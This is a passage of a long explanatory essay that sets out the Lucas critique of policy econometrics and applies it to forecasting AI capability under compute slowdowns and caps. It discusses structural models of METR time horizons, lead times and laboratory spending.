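The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. The variance τ² measures how much individual prices move relative to one another, and σ² measures how much the general price level departs from what people expected. The number c is the response of suppliers who are certain that only their own price has risen. When general inflation is very predictable, σ² is small, suppliers attribute most price rises to their own market, and s is close to c.

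To put invented numbers on this, let c be 0.8, τ² be 3 and σ² be 1, so that s is 0.6. If inflation has averaged 2 percent for decades, people expect 2 percent, and the data follow

output gap = 0.6 × inflation − 1.2

An economist who runs the regression will find this line, and it will predict well year after year. A year of 4 percent inflation does raise output by 1.2 percent. The line also predicts that 6 percent inflation would raise output by 2.4 percent for as long as the government kept it up. But once people expect 6 percent, the constant falls from −1.2 to −3.6 and the output gap is zero. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic and σ² rises to 9, the slope falls from 0.6 to 0.2. In Lucas's notation, λ contains average inflation and σ², and θ contains the constant and the slope, which both depend on λ.

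Adding past inflation to the regression does not help. Suppose half of each year's inflation carries over into the next. The regression then gives coefficients of 0.6 on this year's inflation and −0.3 on last year's. The second coefficient appears only because people use last year's inflation to predict this year's. Economists who tested for a permanent trade-off added such coefficients together, and here the sum of 0.3 would wrongly suggest a lasting gain from inflation.

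In the example, Lucas expects c to stay fairly stable when policy changes, because it reflects how easily firms can store their products and how willing workers are to shift their hours from one period to another. He also sees no reason for τ² to vary with policies that affect total demand. In a footnote, he adds that drift comes from new technology as well as from people adapting to policy, because technology changes the relation between a firm's inputs and its output.

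Lucas himself said that little in his paper was new. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had called a relation *autonomous* if it would continue to hold when other relations in the economy changed. His student Trygve Haavelmo used the example of a car to explain the idea in 1944. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure precisely how speed depends on the position of the accelerator. These measurements are all the driver needs on that road, but they would be useless for predicting the car's speed after someone changes the engine. The laws that govern the engine's parts are much more autonomous than the relation between accelerator and speed.

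### Objections to the remedy

Lucas's followers tried to build models from autonomous parts, mainly people's preferences and the available technology, and to derive θ(λ) from them. These *structural models* were meant to supply the structure that Marschak had called for, but Sims's complaint about "incredible" assumptions applied to them too. A false assumption about how people form plans causes errors, just as a parameter that drifts with policy does. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) found that some models with explicit expectations were less stable over time than the simpler equations they were meant to improve on.

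Sims also questioned what Lucas meant by a change of policy. In Lucas's examples, people expect the current rule to last forever, and when a new one replaces it, they expect the same of that one. If governments change their rules from time to time, sensible people will expect this. Their behaviour may then not change much under a new tax policy, because they had already allowed for such changes. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman credits Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon with showing that the method of Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent is open to Lucas's own objection.

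### Modest interventions

If people are never sure which rule is in force, they have to infer it from what the government does. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) uses this idea to work out when a conventional forecasting model is safe to use for predicting a policy's effects. It divides the effect of a policy into a direct effect, with beliefs about the rule unchanged, and a further effect caused by changes in those beliefs. A conventional model fitted to one period of policy includes only the direct effect, so Lucas's objection matters in practice when the effect of changing beliefs is large.

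They simulated an economy in which the central bank switches occasionally between a rule with money growth of about 3 percent a year and one with 13 percent. People see money growth each month and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, starting from 98 percent confidence in the low-growth rule. The bank then adds the same total amount of extra money in two different ways, measured in standard deviations of its usual monthly surprises:

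- Two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. Confidence in the old rule falls to 4 percent. By the end, the change in beliefs has lowered output by nearly 4 percent, which cancels the direct gain.
- Eight standard deviations a month for four months, then nothing. People quickly conclude that the rule has changed, but go back to their old belief when the extra money stops. After four years the change in beliefs has almost no remaining effect.

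A small policy that persists can reduce a forecasting model's accuracy more than a huge policy that soon ends. Which reduces accuracy more depends on the forecast horizon, because the huge policy greatly disrupts people's beliefs during the first few months.

To judge a proposed policy, Leeper and Zha divide its direct effect by the standard deviation of the effects that ordinary policy surprises have over the same period. They call the policy *modest* if the result is well below 2. Persistent effects can make this ratio large. If each monthly surprise has the same lasting effect, K surprises of size e in the same direction add up to Ke, while K random surprises of size 1 typically add up to about √K. The ratio is then about e√K, which is 4.6 for 48 monthly surprises of size two-thirds. Their simulation gives 4.5 for the price level.

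They applied the measure to American interest rates. Holding the Federal Reserve's main rate at its September 1990 level of 8.2 percent for four years would have pushed output 7 standard deviations below the forecast, so the model's predictions for that policy deserve little trust. Raising the rate by about three-quarters of a point over four months was modest enough for the model to remain usable, at 0.7 standard deviations for output and 1.5 for prices. It would still have had a large effect, raising the estimated chance of a recession in 1991 to 53 percent, from 27 percent under the policy the Fed actually followed.

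The measure has known weaknesses. It can give false alarms, since a policy with a large direct effect may not change people's beliefs when the possible rules are similar. It can also miss a policy that does change beliefs if people were not confident about the current rule.

### Tests of the critique

Lucas's logic is hard to dispute, but the size of the effect has to be measured. Carlo Favero and David Hendry reviewed methods for testing it in 1992. In one common test, researchers find a period in which the behaviour of an explanatory variable changed, perhaps because of a new policy, and check whether the parameters of the equation that uses it stayed the same. If they did, the variable is *super exogenous* in that equation, and Lucas's objection does not apply to that change.

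Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Their own counterexample is the demand for money in Britain, and they report that many other studies reach similar results for other relations. These findings count against treating the critique as a proven fact about economies. Still, an equation that held through past policy changes may not hold through a much larger one.

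Such tests can also miss real shifts. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch 2002, published in a journal in 2005) examined this by simulation, using a model in which people look ahead. Rudebusch generated 5,000 artificial histories for each case, each with 30 years under one interest-rate rule followed by 30 years under another. The rules were based on estimates of how the Fed's behavior had changed. By one estimate, before 1980 the Fed raised its rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation, and after 1987 it raised it by 1.53 points.

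Rudebusch then fitted a conventional model without expectations to the artificial data and tested whether its parameters differed between the two halves. They did differ, because he had built the critique into the simulation. Such a test gives a false alarm about 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed. Even with sixty years of quarterly data, it detected the change in only 6 percent of histories in the median case and never in more than 16 percent.

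He argues that the shifts were also too small to matter much economically. For a small change in the rule,

change in θ ≈ (dθ/dλ) × change in λ

so θ hardly moves if the policy changes little or if behaviour responds only weakly to it. In his model both were true of American monetary policy. The main exception was an economy in which spending responds more strongly to interest rates, where changes in the rule have larger effects on θ.

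Rudebusch also had to make the early rules respond more strongly to inflation than the estimates implied, because the estimated response made his model economy unstable. *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) keeps the weak early response and lets the economy behave erratically. In its simulations, changing the rule alters the size of the random errors as well as the coefficients. After accounting for the change in the errors, it finds that the critique does matter empirically. The evidence from monetary policy thus supports the fairly narrow conclusion that moderate changes in a familiar policy often left useful equations almost intact.

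### When past shocks are enough

In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) found conditions under which an economist can predict the effects of a new rule from past data without specifying a full structural model. The first is that the economy responds in proportion to policy, so that doubling a change doubles its effect. The second is that people care only about the present and expected future values of the policy variable, such as the interest rate, and not about whether those values come from a rule or from a series of exceptions to one.

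Their method imitates the new rule with exceptions to the old one. Suppose that an oil shock raises inflation to 2 percent and the central bank responds with a rate of 3 percent. Past surprises have shown that each extra point on the rate lowers inflation by a quarter of a point. What would have happened if the bank had always set its rate at twice the inflation rate? If v is the extra rate, we need

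3 + v = 2 × (2 − 0.25v)

This gives v = 0.67, a rate of 3.67 percent and inflation of 1.83 percent. The calculation is simple because it covers a single period. If the shock lasts, people's behaviour today depends on the rates they expect later, so the economist must also know how they react to news about the rate in each future period. Surprising people again in each period would not reproduce the new rule's effects, because they would never expect the rule to continue.

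No economist has evidence on all of these announcements. McKay and Wolf used two published series of interest-rate surprises, one mostly brief and the other more gradual, and could imitate several alternative rules quite closely, though they did less well with a rule that fixes the rate permanently. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, doubt that economists can estimate the required responses from the data at all, because when shocks include news about the future, there are more kinds of shock than observed variables.

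Both conditions exclude important cases. McKay and Wolf say their method is poorly suited to policies that change the economy's long-run position, such as a new inflation target. It also fails when people learn something from the policy itself, as in Lucas's own model, where suppliers use their experience of inflation to interpret prices. For both reasons, the method doesn't apply to the Phillips curve example.

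### Flexible predictors

Lucas was criticising equations with a modest number of parameters, but the same problem applies to a neural network trained on the same history, even though it could capture far more complicated patterns. Suppose output responds only to unexpected inflation in one economy, while in another it responds to inflation itself, with an output gap of 0.6 × inflation − 1.2 under any policy. As long as people in the first economy expect 2 percent inflation, the two economies produce identical data. A network trained on those data must predict the same output gap in both economies if inflation rises permanently to 6 percent, but the correct answer is zero in the first and 2.4 percent in the second. Adding layers to the network or more years of data under the same policy would not distinguish the two economies.

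A flexible predictor might learn θ(λ) directly if its training data cover many different policy rules and the rule is one of its inputs. Lucas describes the econometric task as estimating this function. He expected the estimation to work only for rules that people understand, because their response to a series of unannounced decisions depends on what they guess the government is doing.

A language model trained on text about many policies could do better than a network trained only on inflation and output. It might predict the effects of a compute cap by analogy with a fishing quota or an arms-control treaty. That prediction would depend on the policies working in similar enough ways, which is an assumption about structure even though no one has written it as an equation.

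### Technical and behavioural relations in AI

Lucas's distinction between c and σ² also applies to capability forecasts. Some relations in these forecasts are *technical*, meaning that they describe what happens when a computer carries out given instructions, which does not depend on anyone's plans. Others are *behavioural*, meaning that they summarise what developers, researchers, investors and governments chose to do in the circumstances of the time. Many relations mix the two.

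| Relation | Kind | Should it survive a compute cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against compute for a fixed training method | Technical | Yes, within the range that experiments have covered |
| Operations per second from a given chip | Technical | Yes |
| Time horizon against loss | Mixed | Only if developers keep training for similar tasks |
| Division of compute between training, experiments and customers | Behavioural | No |
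| Yearly rate of algorithmic progress | Mixed | Probably not |
| Developers' spending on chips | Behavioural | No |
| Output of chip makers | Mixed | For a year or two, while their factories stay the same |
| Investment and timing of rival laboratories | Behavioural | No |

A scaling law is the clearest technical relation. If a developer trains the same kind of model on the same data with a tenth of the compute, the loss will rise by the same amount whether regulation or a power failure caused the shortage. Leeper and Zha recall Leonid Hurwicz's point from 1962 that a model can be structural for some changes and not for others. A scaling law is structural for changes in the size of a training run that uses a given method, but it doesn't predict which method a developer would choose under a compute cap.

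The yearly rate of algorithmic progress, g in log Y = a + b log C + g t, depends partly on technology and partly on what researchers choose to work on. While compute was growing quickly, researchers had reason to look for methods that help most in very large training runs. The rate is therefore a function g(λ) of compute policy λ, whereas the elasticity b is closer to a technical parameter.

A change in how a laboratory divides its compute can cause the same kind of error as the Phillips curve. Suppose that a laboratory has always used 20 percent of its compute for its main training run and the rest for experiments. A forecaster relates the time horizon to the laboratory's total compute and finds an elasticity of 0.43, which fits every past model. A new law then halves the total, and the forecaster predicts a horizon about 26 percent shorter than it would have been. However, the laboratory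 protects its next release by raising the main run's share to 40 percent. The run is therefore as large as before, and the predicted loss does not occur. Compute for experiments has fallen by more than 60 percent, so progress may slow in later years, when the forecaster no longer expects it to.

Expectations matter here, as in the tax-credit example, because developers order chips and plan data centres long before they use them. A laboratory that expects a limit on compute to end in a year has reason to keep its orders and staff, while one that expects the limit to last may cancel the orders and change its research. The same cut in this year's compute can therefore have quite different effects, depending on what the laboratory expects in later years.

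It is also doubtful that AI developers meet McKay and Wolf's second condition, that only the expected path of the policy variable matters. A laboratory might respond the same way to a chip shortage and to a legal limit that allowed it the same number of chips each year. Its investors might not, because they could also infer from a limit how the government views AI and what it may do next. To test this, a researcher would have to compare how laboratories reacted to sudden shortages, to shortages announced a year ahead and to legal restrictions of similar size.

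### Trusting the trend for small changes

There is a reasonable case for using past relations when an intervention is small and brief. Laboratories already deal with late chips, delayed data centres and tight budgets. An intervention that resembles one of these disruptions gives them little reason to change their research plans or their view of future policy, so an elasticity estimated from past disruptions should still be about right. Many tests have also failed to find Lucas's effect in monetary data, which adds some support.

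The modesty measure gives a rough idea of which interventions count as small. Suppose the training compute of leading models varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. If the trend is two doublings a year, a two-month delay in chip deliveries lowers compute by a third of a doubling, or about 0.4 standard deviations, and a three-year freeze lowers it by six doublings, or 7.5 standard deviations. An intervention's effect on the time horizon is b times the change in compute, and the usual variation in the horizon due to compute is b times 0.8, so b cancels when the first is divided by the second. A regulator can therefore tell whether an intervention is modest before knowing how large its effect will be.

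Slow restrictions are easy to misjudge by this standard because their effects accumulate. If a restriction reduces the growth of training compute from fourfold to threefold a year, compute will be only about 0.4 doublings below its previous trend after one year. After four years it will be 1.7 doublings below, which is more than two standard deviations, and laboratories will have noticed by then that they are working under a new policy.

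The regulator needs an estimate of b even for a modest intervention, though an estimate from the past is then more likely to still apply.

The comparison with monetary policy may also be too favourable. Rudebusch's result depended on small changes in the rule and weak responses to them. A compute cap would be a large change, and a few well-informed companies that plan years ahead may respond more strongly than millions of households and firms tied to existing contracts. The absence of a break in METR's trend after some past policy would not be reassuring either, because METR has measured only a few dozen models, and even 240 quarterly observations were usually too few to reveal a real break in Rudebusch's simulations.

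Finally, Leeper and Zha assume that people start out confident about the current rule. AI developers have little reason for that confidence, because few governments have settled policies on compute. A three-month limit on large training runs would be small by the numbers above, but a laboratory that expected many more limits to follow would start preparing for them.

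## A structural model of compute and task length

To predict the effect of a large or lasting change in compute, a regulator needs a model of how laboratories turn compute into capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) propose one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. It relates METR's time horizon to the compute that a laboratory uses for training and research. They conclude that growth in this compute causes proportional growth in the horizon, so if compute grew half as fast, the horizon would grow half as fast, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 14.

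### Two equations

Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute, E experimental compute and A the efficiency of algorithms, so that AC is effective compute. The first equation is

Y = F(AC)

where F can be any smooth function. Because A and C appear only as a product, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the horizon exactly as much as a 1 percent increase in training compute. If b is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute, then

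growth of Y = b × (growth of C + growth of A)

with growth measured on a logarithmic scale, for instance in doublings a year.

The second equation describes where better algorithms come from. The economist Charles Jones proposed its general form in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity in a whole economy:

dA/dt = κ × E^ψ × A^(1−φ)

Here κ is a constant, ψ measures how much extra progress comes from more experiments, and φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is κE^ψ/A^φ. As algorithms improve, the same experiments yield smaller percentage gains, so a laboratory has to keep adding experimental compute to maintain the same growth rate.

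The growth rate of A stays constant only if E^ψ and A^φ grow equally fast. That happens when

growth of A = r × growth of E, where r = ψ/φ

The system moves towards this *steady state* by itself. If A grows faster than the rate given by the formula, A^φ outpaces E^ψ and progress slows down. If A grows more slowly, progress speeds up. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any gap closes within months because compute has been growing so quickly, so they ignore the transition.

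They then assume that the laboratory always divides its research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then grow as fast as their total, R, and

growth of Y = b(1 + r) × growth of R

The horizon and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the equations, b must also have been constant over that period, which makes F a power law. A forecaster doesn't need separate estimates of b and r, because b(1 + r) is just the ratio of the two past growth rates:

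future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

### Where the causal claim comes from

This formula uses the same two straight lines that, on their own, left the effect of compute undetermined. The effect is now determined by added assumptions, not by more informative data. In the earlier expression for total progress, (b + h)k + g₀, Whitfill and colleagues set h, which links efficiency to the growth of compute k, equal to br, and they set g₀ to zero. All progress in their model therefore depends on compute, so they attribute the whole slope to it. The model also has no term for hidden differences in quality between laboratories, so it assumes there is no selection bias.

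This result depends mostly on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues call this plausible if compute, not research labour, is the main bottleneck, and say they also chose it because it simplifies the result. The assumption excludes a runaway in which AI researchers improve algorithms without more compute.

It also excludes ideas from outside the laboratory. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that academic research often inspires OpenAI's work, and that the residual connections in today's language models owe a lot to computer vision. If only OpenAI slowed down, it could still read other people's papers, so its g₀ would be well above zero. Proportionality is more plausible for a slowdown that affects everyone.

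The available independent estimate of r has the same weakness. Ho and Whitfill put r at about 0.95 for OpenAI by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the combined growth of the company's compute and staff. This method assumes that those inputs caused all the gains in efficiency.

The first equation is also a causal claim that only effective compute affects task length. Changes in A therefore have to cover better data, better tools and longer reasoning at the time of use. Kwa and colleagues noted that models such as o1 and o3 had begun to use more compute while answering, and neither C nor E includes that compute.

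The remaining assumptions determine whether the relation would still hold under an intervention. The power law has to continue beyond the compute levels of 2025, and r has to stay the same when researchers know that compute is scarce. The division of compute between training and experiments also has to stay fixed, which is the weakest assumption because the laboratory can change the division at any time.

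### The test on Llama and Qwen

If b is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute for any fixed algorithm, with the same slope for every algorithm. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. They inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving those measurements less weight.

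The regression used 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. It had a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark, and a single slope for all of them. The slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation that remained after the constants (a partial R² of 0.906).

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the biggest had too little data for its size. To adjust for this, Whitfill and colleagues used Hoffmann's scaling law to calculate each model's loss, and then the least compute that could have reached that loss with the best mix of model size and data. With this measure of compute, the R² rose to 0.949 and the slope was about 0.454. At that slope, doubling training compute would lengthen the horizon by 37 percent.

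Whitfill and colleagues consider the result broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it covers only two families and the line still bends a little. The 30 points also contain less information than 30 independent points would, since the same model appears on several benchmarks.

Like any comparison within model families, the test supports the equation for Y but gives no information about r or about whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues say in a footnote that their observations can't distinguish their model from others with a constant b. A model in which algorithms improve with time alone would pass the test equally well.

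They also used the slope to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress, by dividing the horizon's growth by b and subtracting the growth of training compute. The result was 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. This is close to the 2.7-fold that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found in the losses of published models, but the interval is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

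### Halving the growth of compute

The elasticity of 0.454 is uncertain but still useful, because it shows how much of the disagreement about compute concerns algorithms. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, it doubles 1.71 times a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles twice, and so contributes 2 × 0.454, or 0.91, doublings of the horizon a year. Better algorithms contribute the other 0.81.

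If compute grows only twofold a year, training compute contributes 0.454 doublings of the horizon a year. If algorithmic progress continues at the same pace, the total is 1.26 doublings a year, and the horizon doubles every 9.5 months. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as the Jones equation implies, the total is 0.86 and the doubling time is 14 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a revised horizon of 121 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Starting from that horizon and date, the horizon would reach a working month in mid-2030 in the first case and in late 2032 in the second.

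Kwa and colleagues expected something between these cases, with limits on compute slowing the horizon's growth somewhat and more investment in algorithms partly making up for it. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, investment in algorithms consists entirely of compute, so a laboratory short of compute can't compensate by investing more in algorithms.

The proportional formula works less well for a sudden stop than for a gradual slowdown. If R&D compute stopped growing, the formula implies that the horizon would stop growing too. Under the Jones equation, however, algorithms would keep improving with a constant amount of experimental compute, only more and more slowly. Taking ψ as 1 for illustration and r as 0.95, efficiency would still rise almost fivefold in the first three years of a freeze, enough to double the horizon once. On the old trend, the horizon would have doubled five times. The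 formula describes the steady state, so it overstates the slowdown in the early years of a freeze, even if every assumption in the model is correct.

### Projected slowdowns

Whitfill and colleagues wrote their paper because compute growth may slow without any regulation. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho made the case in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), a newsletter from Epoch AI. They argue that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors will pay for a smaller expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next one. The *lead time*, from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, gets longer as the expansions get bigger:

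| Investment in compute | What the laboratory needs | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented AI chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

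Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times they expect one around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to a trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would explain less than two years of that five-year delay. The full five years depends on delays accumulating from one round of investment to the next.

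They are confident about the direction of the effect but not its size. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas one to two years is more typical. Laboratories can also grow without waiting for new factories by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, according to a newsletter by Josh You listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

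A slowdown caused by construction times would resemble an intervention more closely than one caused by disappointed investors. The time it takes to build a power plant is largely unrelated to the quality of algorithms, whereas investors may lose interest because the models have stopped improving.

Lead times limit a laboratory's total compute more directly than the size of its training runs. Edelman and Ho think that laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving it a larger share. Whitfill and colleagues' assumption of fixed proportions would then fail. In an appendix they calculate the resulting error:

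(experimental share − r × training share) × (growth of C − growth of E)

They find it plausible that either factor is close to zero. With r at 0.95, the first factor is zero only if a laboratory splits its compute almost equally between training and experiments. Elsewhere they assume that training gets a tenth of the total, which makes that factor about 0.8. The approximation therefore depends on C and E growing at the same rate.

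Suppose that growth in total R&D compute falls from fourfold to twofold a year, while the laboratory keeps training compute, initially a tenth of the total, growing fourfold. Experimental compute still grows 1.8-fold in the first year. Once algorithmic progress has adjusted, in the model, the horizon grows 28 percent more slowly than before in that year, rather than 50 percent, and 34 percent more slowly in the second. In the third year the laboratory would have to cut experimental compute by a third to keep training compute growing fourfold, so a regulator who judged the slowdown by the first two years would underestimate it.

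### The forecast delays

To turn growth rates into dates, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D compute for 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They had to make some guesses about which chips OpenAI used, how fully it used them and what they cost. For later years, they used OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, reported by *The Information* in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. In the resulting projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

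The model predicts that AI systems will complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, four years later than the 2029 date from the simple trend. For one-month tasks at 80 percent reliability, the model's date is seven years later than the trend's. For one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability, it is about two years later.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the growth needed to reach them happens during the slow period. Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon's growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone that was due at the start of 2029 then arrives two years late, in 2031, and one that was due at the start of 2031 arrives six years late, in 2037. The 80 percent horizon reaches any given length later than the 50 percent horizon does, so a slowdown delays the 80 percent horizon more.

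Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as primarily illustrative. They released a web tool that converts any path of compute, in operations or in dollars, into a path of time horizons. A regulator could enter the path expected under a proposed limit, and the output would estimate the limit's effect as long as the model's assumptions held under it.

### Adding researchers and diminishing returns

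Leaving researchers out of the model looks like a serious omission, and an appendix to the paper puts them back in. If w is the weight on labour, algorithmic progress in the steady state becomes

growth of A = r × [(1 − w) × growth of E + w × growth of staff]

The paper sets w at 0.67, r at 0.95, and OpenAI's staff growth at 1.6-fold a year. It concludes that halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

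The 0.67 seems to be on the wrong input. It comes from Ho and Whitfill, who use it as the weight on compute, leaving 0.33 for labour. They derived it from OpenAI's 2024 costs. Salaries of $700 million and research compute of $1 billion give compute a share of 59 percent, and adjusting for equity pay and non-research staff raises this to about 75 percent. They averaged the two shares to get 0.67. They also put two-thirds on compute when they calculated their value for r.

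The mistake makes little difference. If compute grows fourfold a year and staff 1.6-fold, halving compute growth reduces the horizon's growth by 43 percent with two-thirds of the weight on labour and by 47 percent with two-thirds on compute. With Ho and Whitfill's own growth rates, about 3.7-fold for compute and 2.3-fold for staff, the reductions are 38 and 44 percent. Labour affects only the algorithmic part of progress, and staff numbers have grown more slowly than compute, so the reduction stays near a half.

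This robustness is limited because the extended model still has no progress from outside the laboratory. If algorithms improved regardless of compute, the reduction would be only 26 percent. The weight on compute equals its share of costs only if markets are competitive and the laboratory can substitute between compute and researchers as the equation assumes.

Whitfill and colleagues add that hiring would probably slow along with compute, since the same investment pays for both, and this would restore the full 50 percent. This assumption is reasonable if investors cause the slowdown, but under a legal limit on chips, a laboratory might spend the money it saved on more researchers. The same fall in compute growth would then have a smaller effect if a government caused it than if investors did.

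Diminishing returns to compute would affect the estimated delays more than labour would. The slight bend in the Llama and Qwen data could mean that b falls as compute increases. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the fit improved to 0.972 and the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. They therefore consider their main estimates of delay a lower bound if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

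The seven-year figure needs some care because a falling b would slow the horizon's growth even if compute kept growing at its old pace. A comparison with the straight trend would therefore count diminishing returns as an effect of the compute slowdown. To isolate the slowdown's effect, a forecaster has to compare two paths of compute under the same falling b. The bend is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own derivation, in which two straight lines imply a constant b. Either one of the lines wasn't quite straight, or something else improved quickly enough to hide the diminishing returns.

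### The model and later evidence

In the model, the horizon and compute must speed up together. In January 2026, METR reported that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Some of this speedup comes from the new task suite, which steepened the trend by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raising GPT-5's by 55 percent. But growth has also been faster since 2024 on the older suite, with the horizon doubling every 109 days.

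Shortening the doubling time of task length from 196 days to 89 makes growth 2.2 times as fast. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to speed up to roughly twentyfold a year for the two growth rates to stay proportional. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose only from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and cheaper chips can't make up the difference. The model's assumption of steady growth therefore no longer holds for the most recent years.

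A likely explanation is that around September 2024, developers learned to train models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI estimates that this method reached the same performance with about a tenth of the training compute. With b at 0.454, a one-off tenfold gain in efficiency adds 1.5 doublings to the horizon. Two years at the 89-day pace produce about 4.5 more doublings than two years at the old pace, so this gain explains about a third of the difference. Developers also kept increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, by one estimate tenfold every four months.

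Such growth can't continue for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain it for only one to two years. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the horizon's growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. METR's tasks are now too easy for the newest models, so they can't show whether the horizon's growth has slowed.

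Forecasts depend heavily on whether the fast pace is temporary. Under proportionality, halving compute growth halves the horizon's growth rate in either case. But if the fast pace continues, the doubling time rises from 89 days to 178, which is still shorter than the trend's doubling time before any slowdown. The predicted dates therefore differ by years even though the estimated percentage effect is the same.

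OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though the company's total R&D compute had increased. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster with the new methods, and applying them to a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken too much time and too many experiments. The structural model can fit this case if A rose by more than C fell, but not if it assumes a fixed ratio of training compute to experiment compute.

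Other models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. Epoch AI reports that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. By METR's revised estimates, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 121 minutes for o3, which is 5.1 doublings. With b at 0.454, a threefold increase in training compute accounts for only 0.7 of those doublings. Nearly all the gain must therefore come from A, and the Llama and Qwen test did not check the equation for A. If that equation is right, a limit on total R&D compute would slow progress far more than a limit on the size of training runs alone.

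OpenAI's plans have also changed since 2025, when it made the forecasts behind the paper's slowdown. In early 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026) gave a figure of $750 billion in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compares the target of about $600 billion that OpenAI gave investors in February with the $856 billion in a July presentation. She warns that the later figure includes infrastructure, so the two may not cover the same things.

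By a rough calculation, the increase could make the slowdown in the model smaller. Edelman and Ho put OpenAI's spending on compute at about $13 billion a year in mid-2025. Assuming a constant growth rate from there, spending would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year to reach the February plan's total of $600 billion for 2026 to 2030, and about 2.0-fold a year to reach the July plan's $856 billion. The recent rate was 2.2-fold. Under proportionality, a 7-month doubling time would lengthen to at most 8.9 months on the February plan and 7.8 months on the July plan. These are upper limits because cheaper chips would reduce the slowdown in both cases.

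But the totals don't show when OpenAI will spend the money. If spending rises steeply until 2028 and then levels off, compute growth could still slow as sharply as in the paper, though from a higher level. The totals also include the compute that serves customers, which the model leaves out.

Other laboratories may not slow at the same time as OpenAI. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 and $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. With b at 0.454 and r at 0.95, this almost fivefold increase implies a doubling time of about six months for Anthropic's models, or less if chips became cheaper. METR's trend follows the best models from any developer, so a forecast based on OpenAI's budget alone can overstate the delay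 at the frontier.

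## Estimating the effect of a change in training method

The structural model combines everything developers know about training into one number, the efficiency of their algorithms. A regulator considering a ban on one training method, or a laboratory that wants to stop using one, needs to know how much of that efficiency comes from the method. Past releases are no better for estimating this than for estimating the effect of compute. But a researcher can study a training method directly by training two models that differ only in that method.

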